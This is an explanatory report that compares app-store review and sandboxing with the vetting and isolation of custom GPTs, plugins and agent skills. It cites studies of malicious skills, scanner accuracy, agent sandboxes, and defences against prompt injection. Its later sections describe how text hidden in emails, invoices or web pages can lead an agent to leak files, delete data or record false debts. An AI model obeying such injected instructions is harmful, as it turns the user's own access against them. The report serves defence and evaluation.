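| 2025 | 500 (assumed) | 175,000 | 6.9 |
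| Late July to mid-October 2026 | 500 (assumed) | 378,000 | 3.2 |

These are upper limits for the assumed staff, because nobody reviews apps for 40 hours a week without breaks, meetings or holidays. In 2009 at least two people studied each app, so each reviewer had less than six minutes per app.

At the 2026 volume, each reviewer would have to review about 151 submissions a day, roughly 50% more than the top of the quota CNBC reported in 2019. Either Apple has hired many more people, or its reviewers now give most submissions very little time.

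Automation makes the second possibility less alarming than it sounds. If software could check four in five submissions so thoroughly that a person needed only one minute to confirm each result, reviewers would have almost 12 minutes for each of the rest, as much as in 2021. Apple says it uses AI in roughly this way, to compare similar apps and flag suspicious changes in updates so that people can concentrate on difficult cases. But this works only if the software correctly identifies which submissions need more attention, because a reviewer would spend just one minute on a harmful app that it wrongly treated as routine.

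Apple could also hire more reviewers. It would need about 1,900 in total to give every submission 12 minutes at the 2026 volume. Gonzalez Rogers thought the scale of review depended on how much Apple chose to spend, and she found an expert's estimate that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75 percent in 2018 and 2019 reasonable. Johnson argues that hiring wouldn't solve the problem, because the amount of labour is a poor measure of how well a store selects its apps.

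Friedman (2026), in *The App Store review process needs fixing*, would rather change how Apple uses its existing reviewers. He objects that they spend time reviewing small fixes to apps that have been on the store for years, yet missed a fake version of the password manager LastPass. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Friedman proposes a programme for trusted developers.

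A developer's good record is useful evidence, but it can't justify skipping the checks on updates. Kotzias and colleagues describe how malware called Necro got into CamScanner, a popular document-scanning app on Google Play. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component from another company. Across all the apps that carried it, Necro reached 680,000 of the devices in the study. A trusted-developer programme would still need automated checks on every update, and a person to review any update that adds unfamiliar code or requests new permissions.

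### Which harms review catches and which it misses

Review is best at catching problems that are visible in the app itself. Automated scans recognise known malware and forbidden functions, and a short test is often enough to find a crash or an unfinished feature. Human reviewers are better than scans at judging whether an app makes sense. The judge in *Epic v. Apple* found that they help to stop malware that poses as a popular app, because they can compare what an app does with what it claims to be. The operating system's permission prompts may not stop such malware, because users who believe they have installed a genuine dating app may well agree to give it access to their photos.

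People can also take context into account. Nudity may be appropriate in a medical app but not in a game. Software can detect that an app is reading the phone's photo library, but Epic's own security expert agreed that software has no general way to tell whether what a user types is private. Human reviewers have also found new threats that automated tools missed, because those tools mainly look for patterns from past attacks.

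The fake Ledger and LastPass apps were visible harms of this kind. A reviewer could have stopped either one by checking whether the company behind the brand had submitted it. More review time, or better software for spotting imitations, should reduce such failures. The overpriced QR reader was also visible but harder to judge, because charging a lot for a simple app is not always fraud.

Extra review time helps much less when the harm isn't visible during the test. An app can change its behaviour after approval by taking instructions from its developer's server, and in 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for turning into something else after review. Reviewers also can't see what happens to data once it leaves the phone. If the budgeting app sends customers' spending records to its company's server for a legitimate purpose, the company could later sell those records without changing the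 code Apple approved.

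## Reviewing chatbots, plugins and agent skills before publication

A custom GPT or an agent skill consists largely of plain-language instructions, and its behavior depends on how a model interprets them each time. Reviewers have less code to inspect than with a mobile app, and a product that behaves well in one test may misbehave in the next.

Amazon faced an early version of this problem with its voice assistant, Alexa. Outside developers write add-ons for Alexa, which Amazon also calls skills, and Amazon certifies them before listing them. Cheng and colleagues (2020) tested this certification by submitting Alexa skills designed to break Amazon's policies. Because every submission broke a policy, the share Amazon approved is its miss rate for those violations.

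Another study looked at more than 90,000 Alexa skills already on the store. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), it found weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions and changes to skills' servers after approval. Research on custom GPTs and agent skills has also mostly examined published products. This approach can reveal bad products that got through, but not what share of bad submissions the reviewers stopped.

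### Custom GPTs and the faults they inherit

OpenAI checks custom GPTs with automated systems, human reviewers and user reports. Shen and colleagues looked for GPTs that visibly broke OpenAI's rules despite these checks. They listed eleven forbidden uses, including fraud, malware and hate speech, then used a scoring system built on a language model, followed by human review, to find GPTs whose names, descriptions or suggested opening questions pointed to one of these uses. They classed 2,051 of the 755,297 GPTs they had collected (0.27 percent) as misused.

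This count is probably low, because it leaves out any harmful GPT with an innocent description. To find some of those, the researchers used VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus and reputation tools, to check the web domains that appeared on GPTs. They found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs, most of them linked to phishing or malware. Some of these GPTs posed as legitimate services, such as new trading platforms. A store could run the same check on every submission.

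Shen and colleagues also tested the misused GPTs with the opening questions their builders had suggested. About 80 percent used no tools, so reviewers had no outside service to examine. GPTs that called outside services answered inappropriate questions more often. In the illegal activity category, their answer rate was on average 22.81 percent higher than that of GPTs without tools.

Testing GPTs' answers can reveal a much higher rate of violations than reading their descriptions. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs in three areas that OpenAI's policies address: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Their software wrote questions to suit each GPT's description, put them to the GPT and had a language model judge the answers. The questions were direct requests, not attempts to trick the GPT into misbehaving. They found that 58.7 percent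 of the GPTs gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's policies. The language model's judgments closely matched human labels, with an F1 score of 0.975. (F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect.)

The figures of 0.27 and 58.7 percent are so far apart because they measure different things. Shen and colleagues examined all the GPTs they could find and counted those whose advertised purpose broke the rules. Rodriguez and colleagues tested GPTs in three sensitive areas and failed any that gave a single bad answer, so a GPT was more likely to fail the more questions it was asked. If a GPT breaks a rule in 5 percent of its answers, ten questions will expose it 40 percent of the time and twenty questions 64 percent of the time. Also, not every violation is dangerous. OpenAI's ban on romantic companions, for example, was a decision about what it wanted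 on its platform.

Rodriguez and colleagues then compared the GPTs with the models they run on, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Most of the violations came from the models. Builders' instructions usually amplified a model's existing tendencies rather than creating new kinds of failure.

If hundreds of GPTs share a fault in the model, reviewers who check them one at a time will find the same fault hundreds of times, and rejecting them all still leaves it in ordinary ChatGPT. If OpenAI corrects the model instead, the correction reaches every GPT that uses it, including those that nobody has reviewed. App stores can't correct apps this way. Apple can tighten its operating system for all apps at once, but if a thousand budgeting apps give bad advice, each developer has to fix their own app.

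The shared model can also spread new faults. When OpenAI moves GPTs to a new model, a GPT that passed review under the old one may start to produce unacceptable output even though its builder changed nothing. Correcting the model also can't enforce every rule, because some rules concern a product's purpose. For example, a GPT that offers to write essays for students to hand in as their own is unacceptable, even if its text sometimes resembles what a model produces when it usefully helps students plan essays. It would make sense for a provider to test the model thoroughly once, then concentrate its review of each GPT on what the builder added.

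### What OpenAI checks in a plugin

Many of OpenAI's rules for plugins resemble those of mobile app stores. They ban copycats, unfinished demos and unofficial connectors to other companies' services. Plugins must suit users aged 13 to 17, and they can't show advertisements, sell digital goods or transfer money. Each one needs a published privacy policy that explains what it collects, why, who receives the data and how long the developer keeps it. Plugins can't collect certain data, including passwords, payment card details, protected health information and government ID numbers.

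Plugins need other rules because a model reads them. Unlike an app's description, which only has to persuade people, a plugin's description also affects when the model uses it. OpenAI therefore forbids descriptions that tell the model to prefer the plugin over others or to use it for requests outside its purpose. A plugin's text, even in encoded form, also can't ask for secrets, override OpenAI's safeguards or conceal what the plugin does.

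OpenAI may reject a plugin if a tool's description is unclear or doesn't match what the tool does. Developers must list each operation as a separate tool, rather than hide several behind one general-purpose tool, because reviewers can't assess an operation they don't know about. Developers also label the tools that change or delete things, and can appeal if the automated review flags a label as wrong.

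Plugins go through automated scans and then to OpenAI's review team, with eight test cases for those that use an MCP server. If a plugin requires a login, the developer must supply a demo account with every feature and some sample data. OpenAI rejects plugins whose demo account needs a new sign-up or a login code that reviewers can't receive. It may also reject a plugin that embeds web pages if reviewers can't assess the pages' content.

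All this gives reviewers much more to work with than a GPT's name and description. But the developer supplies the test cases and runs the server that answers them, so a good result shows only that the plugin can behave well. For skills, the guidelines provide for an automatic scan but don't give its error rates. The best evidence on how well such scanners work comes from community registries.

### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills

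Liu and colleagues looked for suspicious skills in the two community registries by searching for 14 patterns, such as code that collects passwords or runs a program from the internet. Simple text matching works reasonably well on code, but malicious instructions in ordinary prose can take almost any form. The researchers therefore also had a language model, GPT-5.2, check each skill's instructions for attempts to override the user's wishes, hide commands or steer the agent towards unsafe actions.

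The team then tested each suspicious skill three to five times, with different inputs and a 60-second limit. Two researchers independently reviewed any that behaved oddly, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought this at least probable.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
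| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 17.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 20.6% |

Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate tools, including password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Such tools do many of the same things as malware, but with the user's knowledge.

The process also missed some attacks. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and judged 1.9 percent to be attacks that unfold over several sessions. If that share holds for all 4,130, there were about 78 more malicious skills, which would raise the total by half. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that did not go off during the 60-second test. Liu and colleagues did not count these skills as malicious, but the test was too short to show what they would have done later.

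In the 157 confirmed skills, 84.2 percent of the vulnerabilities were in the instruction file and 8.5 percent were in executable code. A scanner that checked only the code would have missed most of them.

### Why estimates for ClawHub differ

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became very popular in early 2026, and its public skill registry, ClawHub, grew as a result. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days. Unlike the registries that Liu and colleagues studied, ClawHub hosts the skills itself and scans them.

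Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, describe three scanners for agent skills. VirusTotal looks for known malware. The second searches for risky patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, partly relies on a language model to judge whether a skill requests more power than it needs. Another language model then bases a verdict on the results and on information such as where the skill came from. In a 31 May 2026 snapshot of 67,453 skills, the verdicts were 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent malicious.

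"Suspicious" here means that someone should look at the skill before trusting it. One example was a Roku TV remote control published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It did what it promised, but it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

It is unclear how far these scans amount to pre-publication review. Koc and colleagues describe them as a gate that skills pass before publication, but *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found no requirement for pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. More than a third of the listed skills had a suspicious verdict, so the verdict evidently serves more to warn users than to stop publication.

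The share of skills that scanners flag varies widely between marketplaces. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that it was 46.8 percent on ClawHub, 23 percent on Skills.sh and 6 percent on SkillsDirectory. The skills may differ between marketplaces, but scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38 percent.

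One reason for false alarms is that scanners often examine a skill without the software project it belongs to. A skill that runs commands on a server looks less alarming if it comes from a project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, comparing each skill with the code and documentation around it. Only 15, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious. This suggests most of the alarms were false, but 0.52 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many were real. The researchers looked for suspicious projects, so they could easily have cleared a malicious skill in a respectable-looking one. They also left out ClawHub, whose skills lack this context.

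In early 2026, some estimates put the malicious share of ClawHub far above the 0.16 percent that Liu and colleagues had confirmed elsewhere. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 percent. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. In March, Cisco put the number at over 800, or roughly 20 percent of the registry, according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

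Researchers at the security company Snyk found at least one critical problem in 534 of 3,984 agent skills, but confirmed only 76 as malicious (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). They had not had time to check everything their scanner flagged, so the true number of malicious skills may lie between the two.

Later scans of ClawHub found much less. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228. The estimates are easier to compare side by side:

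| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Research, early 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Skills judged malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Skills with a critical problem | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Automated verdicts of malicious | 0.3% |
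| Etteib and colleagues | 30,228 on ClawHub | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp | Automated verdicts of suspicious or malicious | 5.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries | Malicious skills confirmed by running them and by hand | 0.16% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. A problem rated critical may be a careless download link, and a suspicious verdict may reflect a poor description. Researchers also disagree about how to classify tools for breaking into computers, which security professionals use legitimately. These tools made up about a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat, whereas Etteib and colleagues put them in a separate category.

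The share of malicious skills also depends on when it is measured, because a few attackers can upload hundreds of skills while a registry is still small. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, and 81 percent came from two accounts. The 824 skills that Koi counted would make up about 20 percent of a registry with 4,000 skills, but 1.3 percent of one with 65,175, even if ClawHub had removed none of them. So the high early figures and the low later ones could both be right.

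### Why most alarms are false

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, about the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A scanner catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones:

- True alarms: 0.95 × 160 = 152
- False alarms: 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992
- Share of alarms that are real: 152 / (152 + 4,992) = 3 percent

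At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 857 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to find the 152 real ones. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.15 percent of harmless skills. Liu and colleagues' first stage performed much like this imaginary scanner, with 3.7 percent of the skills it flagged later confirmed.

The same scanner would be far more useful during an attack. If 12 percent of skills were malicious, as in Koi's audit, it would raise 11,400 true alarms and 4,400 false ones, so 72 percent of its alarms would be correct. Blocking every flagged skill might be sensible then, but in quieter times it would mostly block the work of honest developers.

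Real scanners can be much less accurate than the one in this example. Xiong and Zhang had two people with security experience label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The sample represented a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61 percent of the skills that needed human review and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the rest. The pattern-based scanner caught 22 percent and wrongly flagged 5 percent, while VirusTotal caught 25 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24 percent needed review. The pool was small and "needing review" is broader than "malicious", so these rates may not hold for the whole registry or for malware alone.

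A second check can remove many false alarms. If another scanner with the same accuracy examined only the 5,144 flagged skills, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's, about 144 true alarms and 250 false ones would remain. The share of true alarms would rise from 3 to 37 percent, but the second scanner would miss eight more malicious skills. Two scanners that rely on similar language models may well make the same mistakes, and then the second would help much less.

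Another option is to flag a skill only when the scanner's confidence is very high. Etteib and colleagues did this in a scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. A small model first found the passages most likely to influence an agent, and a larger model checked only those, which kept the estimated cost to $34. Of the 359 flagged skills the researchers reviewed, they classed 131 as malicious, 80 as security tools with both good and bad uses, and 27 as false alarms, and could not classify the other 121.

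Etteib and colleagues report that 83 percent of the alarms were correct, but this leaves out flagged skills that were judged neither malicious nor false alarms. The 131 malicious skills were 36 percent of all those reviewed. In a laboratory test with known answers, the strict setting raised no false alarms but caught only 52 percent of the malicious skills. Stores need clearer rules as well as a better scanner, because two security specialists couldn't agree on a third of the cases.

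### What reviewers need to test

Scanners have particular trouble detecting malicious instructions written in plain language. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated themselves and tested by having an agent run them. The best scanner caught 98.4 percent of the attacks hidden in code, but did badly on attacks that consisted of instructions to the agent. Tests that use only malware found on registries can hide this weakness, because most of that malware comes from one campaign. VirusTotal's detection rate varied by as much as 66 percentage points depending on the samples used.

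A reviewer therefore has to check whether each instruction fits the skill's stated purpose. Sending data to a channel the user has chosen is part of an email summariser's job but not a calculator's. Koc and colleagues found that warnings about data leaving the user's computer were slightly more common among skills that ClawHub judged clean than among those it judged suspicious.

Ou and colleagues built this comparison into a scanner that can run on a small local model. One step infers from a skill's description which abilities it should need, and another judges whether the abilities it has are justified. The scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.905 on Guo and colleagues' benchmark and 0.807 on a set of malicious skills from real registries. But attackers write their own descriptions, so they could still present a malicious skill as a backup tool to give it a plausible reason for copying private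 files.

Reviewers also need to run a product many times. Pandey and colleagues judged that half of the skills they studied could run commands on the user's computer, but saw only about 8 percent do so in testing, which usually lasted a single session. The scanner's verdicts also varied, matching 84 percent of the time when the researchers rescanned 89 skills. Most of the changes were in skills already close to the threshold, but two skills that had looked harmless were now rated suspicious.

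If a plugin does something harmful in one of every 50 runs, running eight test cases once each has only a 15 percent chance of revealing it. A reviewer would need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance. Software can easily run that many tests on a chatbot, but testing is harder for an agent that sends real messages or changes real files, so those tests need dummy accounts and data.

More testing also means that more good products will fail at least once, as happened under Rodriguez and colleagues' strict standard. A store could reject a plugin for a single unauthorised deletion but tolerate clumsy answers below a set rate. Test results depend on the model as well as the plugin, so the store should record which model it used and repeat the important tests when that model changes.

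Approval also does little to protect users unless they receive the files that the reviewers saw. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory direct agents to download skills from their developers' pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 121 listed skills depended on seven abandoned GitHub addresses, which a stranger could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. ClawHub avoids this risk by distributing its own copies. Apple's signatures similarly tie an approved app to the code that reaches the phone.

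Human review of the doubtful cases would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, the 25,504 skills that ClawHub had marked suspicious by the end of May would take one person about two years. A team of 500, roughly the number of reviewers Apple had in 2024, could review them in about a day.

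## Isolating apps and agents from the rest of the system

Some harmful apps will always get past reviewers, so phones also run every app, malicious or not, in a sandbox that limits what it can do. AI companies now build sandboxes for agents too, but isolation protects less there because an agent often needs access to the same mail and files that an attacker wants.

### How a phone confines an app

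On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. A game can open the same files as a word processor, and ransomware can encrypt every document without breaking any of the system's rules. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that Android, by contrast, doesn't treat an app as fully authorised to act for the user. Each app has its own, much narrower rights.

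The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes the layers that enforce this:

1. Android gives each app its own user ID, as if every app were a different person sharing the computer.
2. The app runs in its own process and has a private directory that belongs to its ID.
3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses the ID to decide what the app may touch. If one app tries to read another's private files, the kernel refuses.
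4. A filter limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, the app can make.
5. A further set of rules stops an app from opening its private files to every other app, which careless developers used to do.

For anything else, the app has to go through the operating system. If the budgeting app needs the phone's location, it sends a request to Android's location service, which checks whether that app's ID has the location permission. Two apps can share a photo only if the user picks the receiving app, the first app offers the photo, and the second accepts it. Android makes sure that nothing else passes between them.

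iPhones follow the same principle. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app has a home directory in a random location and can reach other information only through services that the operating system provides. The system's own files are read-only. An app that needs special access, for example to iCloud, must carry an entitlement, a statement of that right that is part of the signed app, so the app can't give itself more rights later.

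An app generally has to exploit a kernel flaw to escape the Android sandbox, so Google has tried to reduce how much of the kernel apps can reach. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities that apps could reach involved a single system call, which Android 6 restricted.

The sandbox is very good at stopping one app from reading or changing another's data. If the budgeting app turned out to be malware, it still couldn't open the banking app's files. But it could display a copy of the bank's login screen and collect the password the user types. The sandbox can't detect a fake screen, a rip-off subscription or a chat app that encourages abuse. Like review, it can't control what a developer does with data the user has handed over.

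### Where agents run and what they can reach

Skills from community registries usually have all the user's rights, as desktop programs traditionally did, so an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in the operating system first. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills could run commands, 35 percent could read files, 31 percent could write them, 31 percent could send data over the network and 13 percent could use credentials such as passwords and access keys. Most of these skills probably have good reasons for these abilities, but little prevents a malicious skill from using them too.

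A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so it has no such access to the user's computer. In this respect it is better isolated than a phone app, although OpenAI's protection does not extend to any outside service it uses.

OpenAI neither vets nor runs custom MCP servers, and its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) tells organisations to treat anything they send to one as shared externally. OpenAI confines the panels these servers display in ChatGPT to a sandbox with limited network access. It also keeps login tokens out of the text the model reads, which makes them harder to steal by manipulating the model. But neither measure limits what a server's owner does with a document the agent has sent there.

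### Sandboxes for agents

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to confine an agent. The lightest option uses the operating system to restrict the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. A container gives the whole agent its own limited view of the computer, but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it offers the strongest separation, but it takes the most work to set up. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that containers and small virtual machines also take time to start, which adds up when an agent runs many short commands.

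Anthropic built the lightest kind of isolation into Claude Code in 2025. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder and a temporary folder. Its network traffic passes through a separate program that blocks any web domain the user hasn't approved. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs both limits. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's secret keys. If only its network access were limited, it could escape the sandbox by changing files and then reach the network.

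In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because Claude Code no longer had to ask before each command that stayed within the sandbox's limits. Users reject only 3 percent of individual requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so fewer prompts may make the remaining ones more useful. The 84 percent figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

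Anthropic's claim at launch that the sandbox keeps even a successful attack of this kind "fully isolated" is too strong. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, the text commands that an agent uses to run programs. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do MCP servers on the user's computer. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, with or without asking the user first, depending on the user's settings. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has chosen otherwise. Users can close most of these gaps by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, but they have to choose to do so, whereas Apple sandboxes every third-party app on an iPhone.

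Strict sandbox limits also hinder legitimate work, which gives users a reason to leave the sandbox off. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving 12 coding agents the same 89 tasks with and without restrictions. The strictest setting allowed connections only to listed addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Under it, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

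Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. These tasks account for at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss, so the worst-affected agent also failed many tasks it could still have done. Overly strict scoring accounts for a small part of the losses. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, which they discovered only when something failed. They often carried on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. Clearer information about the restrictions might reduce the losses.

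Some of the loss came from removing administrator rights, a very basic precaution. That alone lowered the score of the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna from 71.9 to 56.6 percent, and the full restrictions lowered it to 53.9 percent. Phone apps have never had administrator rights, so developers write them to work without those rights, but coding agents work with software and instructions that often assume full control of the machine.

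### How text can take over an agent

Even a perfect sandbox leaves an agent open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. An ordinary mail app displays an email without acting on any instructions in it. A language model receives the user's request, a skill's instructions and an email's contents as one stream of text, and has no completely reliable way to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. An email that tells the agent to forward a document may therefore have the same effect as a request from the user.

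An agent can be tricked into misusing rights it legitimately holds. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. One phone app can sometimes trick another into misusing its access, but the attacker normally needs a flaw in the second app's code. Ordinary sentences may be enough to trick an agent. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which instructions in Reddit comments led a browser agent to leak data from websites where its user was logged in.

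AI companies train models to resist injected instructions and use filters to catch them. These defences help, but Zverev and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to them have repeatedly got through. Larger models are not necessarily safer. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that in two families of small and medium-sized models, the bigger versions followed injected instructions more often.

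An occasional failure matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a sandbox would do for an invoice agent

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a small finance team whose agent sorts invoice emails, extracts totals and saves attachments to a shared drive. The team adds an extension advertised to reconcile invoices automatically, and gives it broad access to mail and files. A week later, the team learns that a confidential attachment has gone to an outsider.

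Suppose the team had put the agent and its extension in a strict sandbox, where they could reach only the mail service, the shared drive and one working folder. The attack might come from a malicious script in the extension or from text that a stranger put in an invoice.

| Harm | Does the sandbox stop it? |
|---|---|
| A script copies passwords saved elsewhere on the computer | Yes, because they are outside the working folder |
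| A script sends invoices directly to an attacker's server | Yes, because the server isn't an approved address |
| A script alters other programs on the computer | Yes, because it can't write to their files |
| Text in an invoice makes the agent email a confidential file to a stranger | No, because the agent may read the drive and send mail |
| Text in an invoice makes the agent delete files from the shared drive | No, if the agent has the right to delete them |
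| A forged invoice makes the agent record a false debt | No, because recording invoices is the agent's job |

The sandbox stops the same harms that a phone sandbox would. The other harms come from access that the agent needs for its work, so the team can prevent them only by narrowing that access. Some limits barely interfere with the work. If the agent can open only the invoices folder, for example, it can't forward the payroll file. Taking away its ability to send mail would prevent all forwarding, but the agent couldn't answer suppliers either.

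*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows how to enforce such limits more firmly. The kernel restricts which functions each agent can call, so an attacker who controls the agent still can't use the others. This works well for functions the agent never needs. But if the agent needs to send mail, whether to allow a message has to depend on its content and recipients.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a sandbox on a coding agent that had to upload reports to an approved service. Hidden instructions told the agent to include a secret in the upload. With the sandbox alone, the researchers saw no harm from the attacks, but the agent succeeded in only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox also blocked legitimate uploads. When they let approved requests through, the uploads worked again, but the secrets went out with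 them to the same permitted address.

The researchers then checked the contents of each upload. A search for lines from the secret file let all the ordinary uploads through but missed two attacks that sent the secret in a different form. A stricter rule, which accepted only the exact report the researchers expected, blocked both attacks tested but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored formatting blocked both attacks and accepted both harmless reports. These were very small tests with a single model, but they suggest a practical approach for the invoice agent. If a reply to a supplier should contain only an invoice number, an amount and a payment date, software can check that it contains nothing else. Such a rule is much harder to write for an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence.

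### Keeping instructions and data apart

A more ambitious defence changes how the agent works, so that text from strangers can't control its actions. One common design uses two models. The first plans the work from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that can't take any action. When the task requires something from an email, the first model uses a placeholder for the content without seeing the content itself.

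Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, applies the same principle with a single model in several separate roles. Suppose the user asks the invoice agent to email this week's total to a colleague, whose address appears in the request:

1. The model sees only the request and a list of tools. It commits to sending one email.
2. It then reads the invoices. It can look up more information, but it can no longer add actions that send or change anything.
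3. The model writes the message.
4. Ordinary software checks that the recipient's address appears in the user's request, then sends the email.

If an invoice contains an instruction to forward a contract to a stranger, the agent doesn't send it, because the plan contains no such email and the user never gave the stranger's address. However, CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of the message, so instructions in an invoice could still cause the agent to report the wrong total or include private details in the email to the colleague.

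Xu and colleagues compared CapLite with four other defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks involving office work, chat, banking and travel. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes rules or a plan that software then enforces. In CaMeL, the model writes a program, and the software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from. The results are averages over 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and give a rough idea of the cost:

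| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded, but the agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a defence. In 43 percent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the plan left out an action that the task required. Other tasks failed because a necessary detail appeared only in the material the agent was reading. The invoice agent would have this problem if the user asked it to reply to every supplier, since the addresses would be in the emails. CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm each address, and the tests counted such requests as failures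 because nobody was there to answer.

Protection seems to reduce task completion much less with stronger models. According to figures that Singh and Srinivasa cite, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' evaluation, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Progent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reduced successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while ordinary task completion fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 percent. Better planning is a likely reason, although these evaluations also differed in other ways. A large AI company may therefore be able to use protection that would make a small model on someone's laptop nearly useless.

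Web browsing is harder to protect than email, because an email shows who sent it, while a single web page can mix a shop's own text with customer reviews and advertisements. In SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues built, website owners label the parts of each page that outsiders wrote and the parts that are private. The agent sees a product's name and price, but a placeholder instead of each review. If untrusted text might have influenced an important action, or private data might reach the wrong website, SPIDES asks the user before going ahead.

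The researchers tested SPIDES with five leading models on 28 websites they had built and labelled themselves. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the output of any model that has read untrusted text. All 56 attacks failed with every model, and the agents completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the ordinary tasks. Against an earlier defence that restricts only the movement of data between websites, 53.2 to 73.2 percent of the attacks succeeded.

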